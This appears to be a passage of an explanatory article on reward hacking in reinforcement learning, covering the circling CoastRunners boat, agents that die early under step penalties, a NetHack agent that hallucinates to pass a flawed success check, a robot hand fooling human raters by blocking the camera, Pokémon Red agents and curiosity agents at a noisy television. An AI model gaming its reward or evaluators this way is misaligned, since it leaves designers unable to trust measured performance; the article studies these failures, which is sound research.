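Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with an agent that steered a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's miniature version deducts 1 point per step and gives a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, so a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point. With a potential, the step back also takes away the 3 points, so the two steps together lose 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

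For the boat, the potential could be the number of targets currently knocked down. It would rise when the boat hit a target and fall when the target came back, so a lap would earn almost no reward. Similarly, the StarCraft designers could have subtracted reward for every shield point an enemy recovered. The same reasoning applies to anything an agent can earn, undo and earn again, such as points for healing in Pokémon.

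Under the theorem, adding a potential leaves the best policy unchanged even when the original reward is a bad one. If the CoastRunners score remained the basic reward and the designers merely added a potential for progress along the course, circling would still be the best policy. To change that, they would have to replace the points for targets. The condition on endings also matters because if the potential is high near the finish line and an episode can end there in a crash, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) rewards the agent for crashing close to the finish.

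A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms, adding such a bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct, whereas a plain bonus keeps adding reward indefinitely. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have nevertheless relied on simpler bonuses, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

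### When dying early pays

Designers who want an agent to hurry often subtract a little reward for every step. This can teach the agent to die early instead of finishing, because dying also stops the losses.

Take a penalty of c per step, a goal worth G points that is T steps away, and a penalty of D for dying, which the agent can manage in d steps. Ignoring discounting, dying is the better choice when

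c(T − d) > G + D

If an agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and has no penalty for dying, it scores higher by dying than by reaching the goal whenever dying saves more than 100 steps. A death penalty of 20 points raises that threshold to 300 steps.

An agent early in training can fall into the trap even when the goal is close. If the goal is 60 steps away, an agent that always reaches it scores 10 − 6 = 4 points. An agent that reaches it in one attempt out of ten, and otherwise wanders until a limit of 200 steps, averages 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.6 points. If it died after five steps, it would score −0.5. Dying is therefore the better choice at its current skill, but an agent that always dies after five steps never gets the practice it needs to improve.

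With discounting, an endless series of step penalties adds up to a finite total of c/(1 − γ), which is 10 points here if γ is 0.99 and 100 points if it is 0.999. A death penalty above that total makes dying worse than waiting forever, so designers who raise γ may have to raise the death penalty as well.

This reflects a general difference between games that end and games that don't. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the best policy in a game that goes on forever. In a game that can end, it makes ending early more attractive, because the agent receives no rewards, positive or negative, afterwards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works will seek certain and immediate death whenever it can if all its rewards are negative, and that shifting the rewards upwards can make it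 avoid death.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) makes the same point about ordinary game agents. A reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game in which surviving longer means scoring more. An agent given negative rewards will try to end the episode as fast as it can. Neither work describes a game agent that learned to kill itself. The Minecraft agent that failed to make an iron sword may have had rewards that favoured dying, but its training was too short to show whether it would have learned to die.

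### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Two rewards that each seem to work may still cause trouble when combined, even if the designer avoids loops and step penalties. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in the dungeon game NetHack.

The researchers wanted to give an agent some common sense about the game. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." They showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model, and asked it which was the better sign. They used its answers to train a reward function that scores messages, and they reduced the reward for messages that kept recurring within an episode. An agent trained on this reward alone played cautiously. It killed more monsters, lived longer and even scored higher than an agent trained on the game's score.

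The researchers then added the reward for a specific task, which was to find a character called the oracle several levels down in the dungeon. The task paid 50 points for standing next to the oracle. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations, but the agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded in about 30% of its attempts. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.)

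Klissarov and colleagues saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and the shapes keep changing. The agent found another monster, stood next to it without attacking and waited until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that judged success checked only for the oracle's symbol on a neighbouring square, so it counted the task as complete. Pressing Enter changed the shapes without letting any time pass in the game, which made the wait less dangerous.

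Klissarov and colleagues accurately call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward produced the trick alone, but the two rewards did not contribute equally. The check for the oracle was flawed from the start, but an agent trained only on the task reward did not exploit the flaw, probably because it was not good enough at the game to survive, find the mold and discover what eating it does. The language model's reward supplied that skill. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in current language models, whose hacks grow more sophisticated as the models improve, although the evidence is mixed on whether the hacks also become more frequent.

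When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without really changing the meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. They also tried a corrected task that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. The method could therefore teach an agent to do the real task, but the faulty check had made an easier alternative available.

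### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Hitting targets was meant to be a means of racing well, but the boat was rewarded for it as an end in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing the two can lead to the worst possible outcome.

Their example has three situations, which can be pictured as rooms. An agent waits in a hall, where a door opens with a small probability at each step. The door leads to a passage, where the agent loses 1 point per step. The passage leads to a treasure, and then the agent returns to the hall. If the door opens once in 100 steps on average and the treasure is worth 200 points, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 199 points, or about 1.95 per step.

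Now a designer tries to encourage the agent by giving it 2 points, 1% of the treasure's value, for each step in the passage instead of deducting 1. A full round earns 202 points, or 1.98 per step, which is less than the 2 per step the agent gets for standing still in the passage. The agent that maximises this reward therefore stops just short of the treasure and stays there forever. Under the original reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst average any policy can get.

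Marklund and colleagues define the confusion precisely. Let r be the true reward and V* the value function of the best policy, so that V* is high wherever large rewards lie ahead. A proxy reward r̂ confuses means with ends to degree β if, apart from changes of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

In the three-room example, any degree of confusion β above zero can make the best policy under r̂ the worst one under r, if the treasure is large enough and is behind a rare enough door.

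The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot collect the large reward often and can stay indefinitely in a place that is valuable only because of what comes next. Both are true of a boat race, where a boat finishes once but can hit reappearing targets repeatedly. Both are also true of NetHack when designers use its score as the reward. The aim is to bring an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon, which agents almost never manage, but killing monsters also raises the score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

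The proof covers only the three-room example. Marklund and colleagues have no general theorem yet, and they expect their definition to be too strict for most real rewards. But the proof does explain why the form of a bonus matters so much. Klassen points out that V* would be an ideal potential, because it would make learning very easy without changing the best policy. Using V* as a potential gives the agent a bonus for entering the passage, removes it when the agent leaves, and adds nothing for standing still, whereas using V* as a reward gives the bonus again at every step.

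People can create the same confusion without writing a reward function. In a common method, they compare short clips of an agent's play, and a program infers a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent earned more reward, but they may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips this way, and the program gets unlimited comparisons between pairs of single moves that share a starting point, the reward function it infers is V*.

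Something like this seems to have happened in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent could keep collecting it indefinitely. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by the reward earned in it plus the value of the position where it ends, and to learn the two separately.

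### When more training helps

The boat's agent had learned the reward correctly, as had the agents that camped in NetHack or stood on the ladder. Researchers can distinguish such agents from one that has not learned enough by comparing what the habit and the intended behaviour earn under the reward as written. If the habit earns more, as circling did in CoastRunners, further training on the same reward will strengthen it. The hallucinating agent probably belongs in this group too, since it succeeded less often when it had to find the real oracle.

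If the intended behaviour earns more reward, the agent is stuck, and better training can free it. The beginner that dies after five steps is one example, and VPT is a real one. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch involved in the failed attempt to train VPT's basic imitation model with rewards. By clicking on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make the item appear without crafting it. It could not use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected these rewards and never got the working crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe and progress further. The version of VPT with extra training on early play already knew how to craft properly and did not get stuck. Real tools led to much larger rewards later, so relying on the glitch earned less even under the faulty reward function.

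To stop the boat from circling, the designers would have had to change the reward or restrict the agent in some other way. OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or having people rate its runs. It also suggested training the agent on many racing games so it could learn what they usually reward, but warned that this could mislead the agent in a new game where, for example, leaving the road is much more serious. OpenAI did not report testing any of these ideas on CoastRunners.

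Agents can also exploit human ratings. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to place itself in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on the video. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposes keeping the flawed reward but requiring the agent to stay close to some reference behaviour. He reports that this works better than earlier methods in realistic tests. If the reference were human racing, the boat could still learn to take corners faster than people do, but circling in a lagoon would be so unlike human racing that the extra points might not make up for the difference. It is hard to choose how strongly to hold the agent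 to the reference, because a boat that is never allowed to depart from human racing cannot learn to race better than humans.

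## Pokémon Red: an agent that shunned the place where it lost points

A reward can also keep an agent away from somewhere it needs to go. Peter Whidden, a software engineer, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and described it in a 2023 video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, that drew millions of viewers. The agent stopped entering Pokémon Centers, where players heal their team, after it lost points in one. Many viewers and journalists called this trauma.

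The evidence that the agent stayed away from Pokémon Centers is Whidden's own account of its play, but why it did so is less certain. In a 2025 study of the same game, agents almost never entered a Pokémon Center unless they were rewarded for healing, so Whidden's agent might have stayed away even if it had never lost points there.

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game for the Game Boy. The player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and sends up to six of them into turn-based battles, where they gain levels by winning. The first big opponent is Brock, who runs the gym in Pewter City. The second is Misty, who runs the gym in Cerulean City, which the player reaches through a cave called Mt. Moon. A Pokémon Center heals the whole team for free and has a computer where players can store Pokémon they don't want to carry.

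### Two rewards and the habits they produced

Whidden's agent saw the screen and pressed buttons. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, it played 40 games at once, each covering two hours of game time in about six minutes. It played for more than 50,000 hours in total, or over five years. At two hours per game, that would be about 25,000 games, or 625 rounds of 40.

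At first the agent earned a point whenever enough pixels on the screen differed from the screens the program had stored. In one attempt, it stood still in Pallet Town, where the game starts, in a spot with animated water and grass and people pacing around. The movement kept changing enough pixels to earn more points. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden's conclusion in the video that, by the project's own objective, "admiring the scenery is more rewarding than exploring the rest of the world".

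Mt. Moon probably caused the opposite error. Its passages look so alike that an agent could enter a new one and see a screen too similar to the stored ones to count as new. The agent got deep into the cave but did not find the way out. A stricter threshold for new screens would have made the water less attractive but the cave even less rewarding, so no single threshold was likely to solve both problems.

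The second version of Whidden's code, PWhiddy's *PokemonRedExperiments*, avoids the conflict by rewarding the agent for reaching new map coordinates instead of for seeing new pictures. The agent then earns nothing for standing by the water but is rewarded for each new stretch of cave. Agents trained with this version reach Cerulean City. However, this version also includes other changes, and Whidden had already got an agent through the cave by changing some rewards and the learning algorithm together, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from rewarding coordinates.

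An agent that earned points only for new screens had no reason to fight, so it ran away from every battle. Whidden therefore added a reward for the total level of the Pokémon in the team. The agent began to fight, catch Pokémon, and buy Magikarp, a fish that is almost useless in battle and that a man near Mt. Moon sells at a high price. Magikarp comes at level 5, so buying one immediately adds five levels to the team, while a stronger Pokémon needs many battles to gain as much. The agent bought it more than 10,000 times. The man sells only one per game, so the agent must have bought it in that many separate games, perhaps 40% of all it played.

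This is a mild case of reward hacking. Whidden wanted a strong team, and the total level is only a proxy for strength. Six level 5 Pokémon have the same total level as one level 30 Pokémon, but they would easily lose to it.

Another odd habit turned out to be good play. At the start of each game, the agent took the same roundabout path to its first wild Pokémon. Whidden discovered that this series of button presses guaranteed a catch with the first ball. The game's random numbers depend on the player's inputs and their timing, and the training games began from the same saved position, so the same button presses produced the same result. The path would become a quirk only if the agent kept taking it from a different starting position, where it no longer worked.

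### What a visit was worth

The reward for levels also meant that the agent could lose points at a Pokémon Center. Pressing buttons more or less at random, the agent sometimes used the computer there and stored some of its Pokémon. Stored Pokémon did not count towards the team's total level, so the reward fell. A press account, *AI trained to play Pokemon Red Version behaves strangely human*, puts the loss at half of that total.

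Suppose the team has three Pokémon at levels 13, 7 and 6, and each level is worth one point. If the agent stores the two weaker ones, its total falls from 26 to 13, a loss of 13 points. Healing earns nothing directly, since the reward has no term for it, but a healthy team wins more battles. Say this brings two extra levels before the game ends. If p is the chance that a visit ends in such a deposit, the visit is worth

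2 − 13p

This is negative whenever p is above about 15%. A beginner that makes a deposit on 30% of its visits loses an average of 1.9 points per visit and is better off outside. An agent that goes straight to the nurse and makes a deposit on only 2% of its visits gains 1.7 points. Staying outside therefore helps only an agent that often makes deposits, much as the bottom row of Sutton and Barto's grid is bad only for an agent that keeps bumping into the wall. But an agent that stays outside gets no practice at avoiding the computer.

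If the reward is the change in the total, the agent could also have recovered its lost points by withdrawing the Pokémon, as with the potential-based bonuses described for the boat. But withdrawing it requires a sequence of correct menu choices, which an agent playing almost at random rarely makes.

Ignoring falls in the total while still rewarding every rise would have created a new problem, because the agent could repeatedly store and withdraw the same two Pokémon and earn 13 points each time. Rewarding the agent only when the total exceeds its previous high would prevent both the loss and the loop, but it would not stop the agent from buying Magikarp. GamesRadar reports that Whidden changed the rewards and that the agent stopped avoiding the Centers.

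### The hot stove effect

An agent that stays away from a place gathers no evidence that the place is safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the human version of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will not sit on one again, hot or cold. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change. Denrell and March showed that this can arise simply because learners repeat what has worked, though researchers usually attribute it to character.

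Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of earning 3 points each time it visits a building and a 20% chance of losing 7. Visiting earns an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 point, so it is better than staying away, which earns nothing. Suppose also that the agent keeps a running average of its results and never goes back once that average falls below zero.

- With a probability of 20%, the first visit goes badly. The average is −7 and the learner gives up.
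- With a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, the first visit goes well and the second badly. The average is −2 and the learner gives up.
- With a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%, the third visit is the first bad one. The average is −0.33 and the learner gives up.

By then, 48.8% of learners have given up for good on a building that would have helped them. Some of the others will give up later, after a run of bad luck.

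If the numbers are reversed, so that a visit loses 3 points with a probability of 80% and earns 7 with a probability of 20%, the average is −1. A learner that is lucky at first keeps going back until its average falls below zero. Every learner therefore ends up avoiding the bad building, but about 60% also end up avoiding the good one, because a learner whose average for that building falls below zero stops visiting and doesn't correct its underestimate.

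Game agents rarely avoid anything completely, because their policies keep some randomness. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that only choose an option less often when they think it is worse. The bias remains, because underestimates are still corrected more slowly than overestimates. Suppose an agent normally visits a place three times in each of 40 parallel games, or 120 times per round. If it goes in only 1% as often, it makes 1.2 visits per round, and collecting evidence from 50 visits takes about 42 rounds instead of less than one.

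People often break out of this pattern because of someone else. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, notes that friends and bosses get people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Only the designers can do this for a game agent, for example by starting some games inside the building, as in the proposed test with dark rooms in Minecraft.

### Was one deposit enough?

In the video, Whidden says that "a single event with an extreme reward value can still leave a lasting impact", and that losing its Pokémon once made the agent avoid Pokémon Centers in all future games. This became the most repeated part of the story, but it doesn't fit well with how such agents learn.

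Whidden's original code used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. PPO collects play from all the parallel games, updates the policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected, then discards that play and collects more. A single deposit therefore counts alongside play from the other 39 games. Suppose each of the 40 games contains one visit, a normal visit earns 1 point and a visit with a deposit loses 13. With one deposit, the average is (39 − 13)/40 = 0.65 points, so visiting looks worthwhile. The average becomes negative only if there are at least three deposits in the same round.

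All 40 games also use the same policy, so they share the same tendency to make accidental deposits. If the agent has a 10% chance of making a deposit on each visit and visits once per game, a round contains four deposits on average, and the chance of one or none is 8%. If deposits are so rare that only one ever happens, hundreds of normal visits should outweigh it. Either way, a single deposit is unlikely to have caused the avoidance once the agent visits regularly.

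A single deposit is a more plausible cause early in training. If just one of the 40 games reaches a Pokémon Center and that visit ends in a deposit, the agent's only evidence about the place is a loss of 13 points. PPO limits how far one round can change the policy, typically by removing the incentive to change an action's probability once it has moved by 20%. But walking to a building takes many actions. If ten actions in a row each became 20% less likely, the chance of completing all ten would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of what it was. A probability can also move by more than 20%, because changing the network for one situation also changes it for similar ones.

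So one extreme loss could start the avoidance if the agent had little other experience of the place, and the hot stove effect could then prolong it. Repeated deposits across the parallel games seem a more likely cause. Whidden may also have meant one deposit per game, which would fit the mathematics better. Researchers could tell which happened from a log of deposits and visits in each round before the agent began to stay away.

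### Agents that never needed a bad experience

The 2025 study makes it doubtful that the deposits were needed at all. Its researchers trained PPO agents to play to the end of the story in Cerulean City, then removed or changed parts of the reward to see what each part did. Most of the agents skipped the game's opening errand, a parcel delivery, and began with their first Pokémon already chosen. The reward had four terms:

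R = R_event + R_nav + R_heal + R_lvl

R_event pays for events in the story, such as winning a gym leader's badge, R_nav for visiting new coordinates, R_heal for restoring health and R_lvl for the team's levels. The standard agent starts with Squirtle, a water Pokémon, and others start with Bulbasaur, a grass type, or Charmander, a fire type. The table gives averages per game, with human players for comparison:

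| Player | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Pokémon Center visits | Heals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100% | 100% | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Standard agent | 85% | 27% | 19.1 | 12.8 |
| No reward for levels | 79% | 31% | 20.3 | 11.7 |
| No reward for healing | 91% | 7% | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| No reward for navigation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Much larger reward for navigation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 0% | 88.2 | 399.3 |
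| Bulbasaur, no reward for healing | 26% | 0% | 0.01 | 8.7 |

Without the reward for healing, the standard agent visited a Pokémon Center about once in 25 games. The researchers repeated the comparison with four other versions of the agent, including one that started with Bulbasaur and one that played with faster text. In all five pairs, the agents that earned points for healing made between 19 and 111 visits per game, while the agents without that reward made at most 0.04. The two agents in each pair faced the same risk at the computer, so that risk cannot explain the difference.

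Healing matters less to these agents than it might seem, because the penalty for losing is small. When the last Pokémon faints, the player wakes up with a healthy team at the most recently visited Pokémon Center, or at home if there was none. The standard agent lost this way about nine times per game, compared with two for humans. An agent that never visits a Center has to walk all the way back from Pallet Town each time. Visiting one would shorten the walk, but that benefit comes long after the visit.

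Whidden's agent may have been in the same position, since it initially got no reward for healing. One could test whether the deposits mattered by training two copies without that reward and making only one of them lose points for storing Pokémon. If both stayed away, the deposits would not be needed to explain the habit. If only the copy that lost points stayed away, Whidden's explanation would be right.

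### Bulbasaur's endless battle

The reward for healing that brought agents into the Pokémon Center also kept some of them from progressing. The agents that started with Bulbasaur beat Brock in 95% of games and nearly always went on to Mt. Moon, but never reached Cerulean City on the other side. They stayed in the cave to fight Zubats, wild bats that restore their own health by biting. Bulbasaur has a move called Leech Seed, which drains health from the opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur. With both sides healing, a battle could go on almost forever, and the agent collected a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center to collect another healing reward.

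The loop resembles the boat's in the lagoon, because the agent gained reward for every recovery and lost none for the damage. The habit depended on the starting Pokémon as well as the reward. With Charmander, at least one training run in five produced a different version, in which the agent fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and went home to be healed by the player's mother.

Removing the reward for healing stopped both the endless battles and the visits to Pokémon Centers. The Bulbasaur agent then reached Cerulean City in 26% of games. The standard agent beat Misty in 7% of games, down from 27%, though results varied so much between training runs that the size of this drop is uncertain. Rewarding the agent for the furthest point it has reached in the game since its last heal, or for healing only when its team is weak and has made progress, might keep it visiting Pokémon Centers without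 bringing back the endless battles.

The other reward terms had side effects too. Without the reward for levels, agents often fled from wild Pokémon, as Whidden's did before he added one, and carried 1.6 Pokémon on average instead of 3.5. They still got slightly further through the game than the standard agent, which suggests that much of the collecting did more to raise the reward than to help agents progress. Without the reward for navigation, agents visited only 35 coordinates per game, compared with 4,275 for the standard agent. With a navigation reward about ten times larger, they still visited fewer coordinates than the standard agent (3,284) and almost never beat Brock, presumably because the other rewards now had too little influence.

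One preference came from the discount rate alone. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, the worst choice against Brock's rock Pokémon. Squirtle, the best choice, takes one more step to reach. Choosing any of them earns a reward immediately, and with the study's discount rate of 0.997, one step of delay reduces that reward by 0.3%. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, by which time a reward is worth only 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.012%, of its full value. To make up for the extra step, Squirtle would have to earn the agent about 25 times the starting reward at Brock's gym. The agent would have taken whichever Pokémon was nearest, though someone watching might think it liked Charmander.

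### Penalties for going in circles

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) tried to prevent such habits. They trained PPO agents on three short tasks from the beginning of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. Their early agents paced between two tiles, pressed the A button repeatedly or did nothing, and one learned to save the game.

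Mudireddy and Patibandla added several penalties. An agent lost a little reward when it visited the same tile more than three times in an episode, and more after the fifth visit. It also lost reward for repeating a pattern in its last 20 actions, for repeatedly returning to the same small area, and for pressing the same button more than three times in a row. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or if the program detected repeated patterns more than 20 times. The share of episodes counted as loops fell from 41.2% in 1,000 episodes before the change to 4.7% in 1,000 episodes after it.

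The fall is large, but the measure favours the penalties because the researchers counted the same repeated visits and patterns that the program penalised. An agent could walk nine times around a 50-tile circuit, making no progress for 450 steps, and not be counted as looping if the pattern detector missed it. How often agents complete their task would be a better test. Agents with the full system left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and beat the rival in about half, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no matching figures for agents without the penalties.

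When the researchers first penalized loops and repeated button presses heavily, returns became very negative and training collapsed. Penalties about a tenth as large, between 0.02 and 0.2 points, worked better. An untrained agent can hardly avoid repeating itself, so heavy penalties apply to nearly everything it tries and outweigh the small rewards for progress.

### Causes and symptoms

The reward in PokeRL includes 0.2 points for each tile of distance moved. If the program measures distance from one step to the next, pacing back and forth for 100 steps earns 20 points, as much as reaching the tall grass. A penalty of 0.2 points per step cancels this exactly, so for an agent that paces between two tiles, it has the same effect as removing the distance bonus.

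The penalties for repeated visits discourage only the loops that the designers thought of. An agent can still walk three times around a circuit of 12 tiles, earn 7.2 points for distance before the penalties begin, and then move on to another circuit. Without the distance bonus, walking in circles would earn nothing anywhere.

Penalties for revisiting squares can also discourage good play. In the full game, people pace back and forth in tall grass to meet wild Pokémon and gain levels, and they cross the same squares in town many times. An agent that loses points whenever it crosses a familiar square could learn to avoid the area around a Pokémon Center only because it has walked there before.

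Two other changes in PokeRL did remove the causes of unwanted behavior. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction may only turn the character, and a second press moves it. Early agents spun on the spot because their designers had treated one press as one step, and the problem disappeared when the program pressed twice. PokeRL also gave the agent a map of the tiles it had already visited. In the task of reaching the grass, the map raised the share of Pallet Town that the agent explored from 12% to 41%. Without the map, the agent could not tell when it was revisiting tiles, so a penalty for doing so would have appeared arbitrary given what it could observe.

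Designers can also remove the choice that leads to a habit. Mudireddy and Patibandla removed the Start and Select buttons, which stopped the agent from saving the game. *The Environment* describes a separate attempt to train an agent to finish all of Pokémon Red, in which the program takes over more choices. It throws away unneeded items when the bag is full, supplies unlimited money and uses some abilities for the agent. Removing a choice reliably stops the habit, but the agent learns nothing about the decisions it no longer makes, and the habit could return if someone restored the buttons.

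Continuing to train an agent after switching off a penalty would show whether the penalty was only suppressing a habit that still earned reward. If so, the agent would start to circle again. If it doesn't, either the incentive is gone or the agent has found something better to do.

### Why "trauma" is a metaphor

Whidden said in the video that the agent does not have emotions as a human does, though the comparison with trauma was more popular than this caveat. The comparison is accurate in one respect, because a bad outcome can make a learner avoid a whole place, including parts that did no harm, such as the nurse's counter.

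The rest of the comparison does not hold. A traumatised person remembers the event or reacts to reminders of it with fear, but Whidden's agent started each game with no record of earlier ones. PPO had discarded the gameplay data that included the deposit, leaving a slightly different network that made certain button presses less likely. The same process made the agent buy Magikarp, which can be explained without assuming that the agent liked it.

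The metaphor also suggests that the agent needed reassurance from many safe visits to the Pokémon Center, which may be the wrong remedy. Safe visits would help if the agent had underestimated the value of going there. But if healing earned too little under the rewards Whidden had written, the agent would have had no reason to go back, however many safe visits it made.

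## Agents rewarded for curiosity: television screens and dark rooms

The Pokémon agent stood watching animated water because new-looking screens earned it points. Such a reward is intrinsic, meaning the program calculates it from the agent's own experience rather than from the game's score. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to get agents to explore. Depending on the formula, these rewards can draw an agent to a flickering screen, a dangerous monster or an empty dark room.

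Researchers have seen agents linger at screens and near monsters. The idea that agents would prefer dark rooms comes mainly from a philosophical argument about agents that avoid surprise. Agents designed to avoid surprise have played several games well, but their designers chose games in which a player who does nothing soon gets into trouble.

### Rewarding prediction errors

A common curiosity reward pays the agent for events that it could not predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* describes a version with four steps:

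1. The agent sees a picture xₜ and takes an action aₜ.
2. A network called the forward model, f, predicts what comes next. It predicts a short list of numbers that summarises the next picture, φ(xₜ₊₁), because predicting every pixel works badly.
3. The program compares the prediction with the outcome and pays the squared difference as a reward: rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²
4. The forward model trains on the outcome, so the same event earns less next time.

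If the model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the outcome is (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After some practice the model might predict (0.5, 0.3), and the reward for the same outcome would be only 0.02.

This helps in games that rarely give points, because the curiosity reward varies from place to place from the start. It fades in places the agent has visited often, so the agent keeps moving outwards to less familiar places until it finds the real reward.

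The study tested this in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could only walk forwards, turn by 15 degrees or stand still. Agents whose only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also earned the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

Curiosity can even replace the score as an agent's reward. Trained on curiosity alone, one version of the agent outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, and another got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, a curious agent keeps hitting bricks because this leaves patterns that are harder to predict. It also avoids dying, although death carries no penalty, because dying returns the game to a starting position that the agent can already predict well.

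### A television in the maze

Some events stay unpredictable however much the model learns. Researchers had long imagined a curious agent stuck in front of a television showing random pictures. The researchers in the 2018 study did not see this in their ordinary games, so they put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel.

The television drastically slowed learning, but in long runs agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

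A curious agent can get more reward from changing television channels forever than from reaching its goal. In its general form, the study's curiosity reward is −log p, where p is the probability the forward model gave to what happened. If the television has 16 equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give each only a probability of 1/16, so every press of the button earns log 16, or about 2.77 points. Suppose the curiosity reward is multiplied by 0.01, as in some of the study's Atari tests, and the discount rate is 0.99. Pressing the button forever is then worth 0.0277/(1 − 0.99) = 2.77 points, while reaching the goal once is worth at most 1.

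The television also slowed down agents that used a version of the summary φ trained to tell which action the agent had taken between two pictures. Such a summary can leave out things the agent does not influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, but the agent does influence a television when it holds the remote control.

The agent at the television is reward hacking, because the designers meant the curiosity reward to make it explore.

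### Random network distillation and the skulls

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues found the same problem in an unaltered part of a game, which they reported in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They trained an agent with a prediction-error reward on Montezuma's Revenge, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent at the boundary therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, so the reward for crossing never faded.

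Burda and colleagues point out that a prediction can fail because the model was trained on too few examples, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because its training went badly. Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore.

Their remedy, random network distillation (RND), asks a question that always has the same answer. One network, g, gets random settings that never change, and it turns any picture x into a list of numbers. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the remaining error:

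r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The agent earns little reward for seeing a familiar picture, even if it could not predict that the picture would appear. It is no longer drawn to the boundary between the two rooms, because both rooms look familiar. A television with 16 channels should also earn it little reward once it has seen each channel often enough. White noise is harder to deal with because it never shows the same picture twice.

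In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent scored 8,152 points on average, compared with 400 for the prediction-error agent, 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

The agent also had a habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous things. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

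They suggest that dangerous situations are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. A simpler curiosity reward, 1/√n for a situation the agent has met n times, shows how rarity raises the reward. If the agent has been in a safe corridor a million times and in mid-air above a skull 10,000 times, the corridor earns 0.001 points and the mid-air moment earns 0.01, ten times as much.

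The way the researchers counted rewards may have contributed. They let the curiosity reward continue after a game over, because a player who expects to lose everything by dying may become too cautious to try a difficult jump. The agent could still lose future points by dying, but it started dancing only when it expected few more, so dying meant little more than walking back through familiar rooms. A death penalty like the Minecraft survival agent's would have strongly discouraged it from approaching the skull.

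### One dark room under two rewards

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the reward around. Their agent estimates how likely each situation s is, given what it has met so far in the episode, and receives

r = log p(s)

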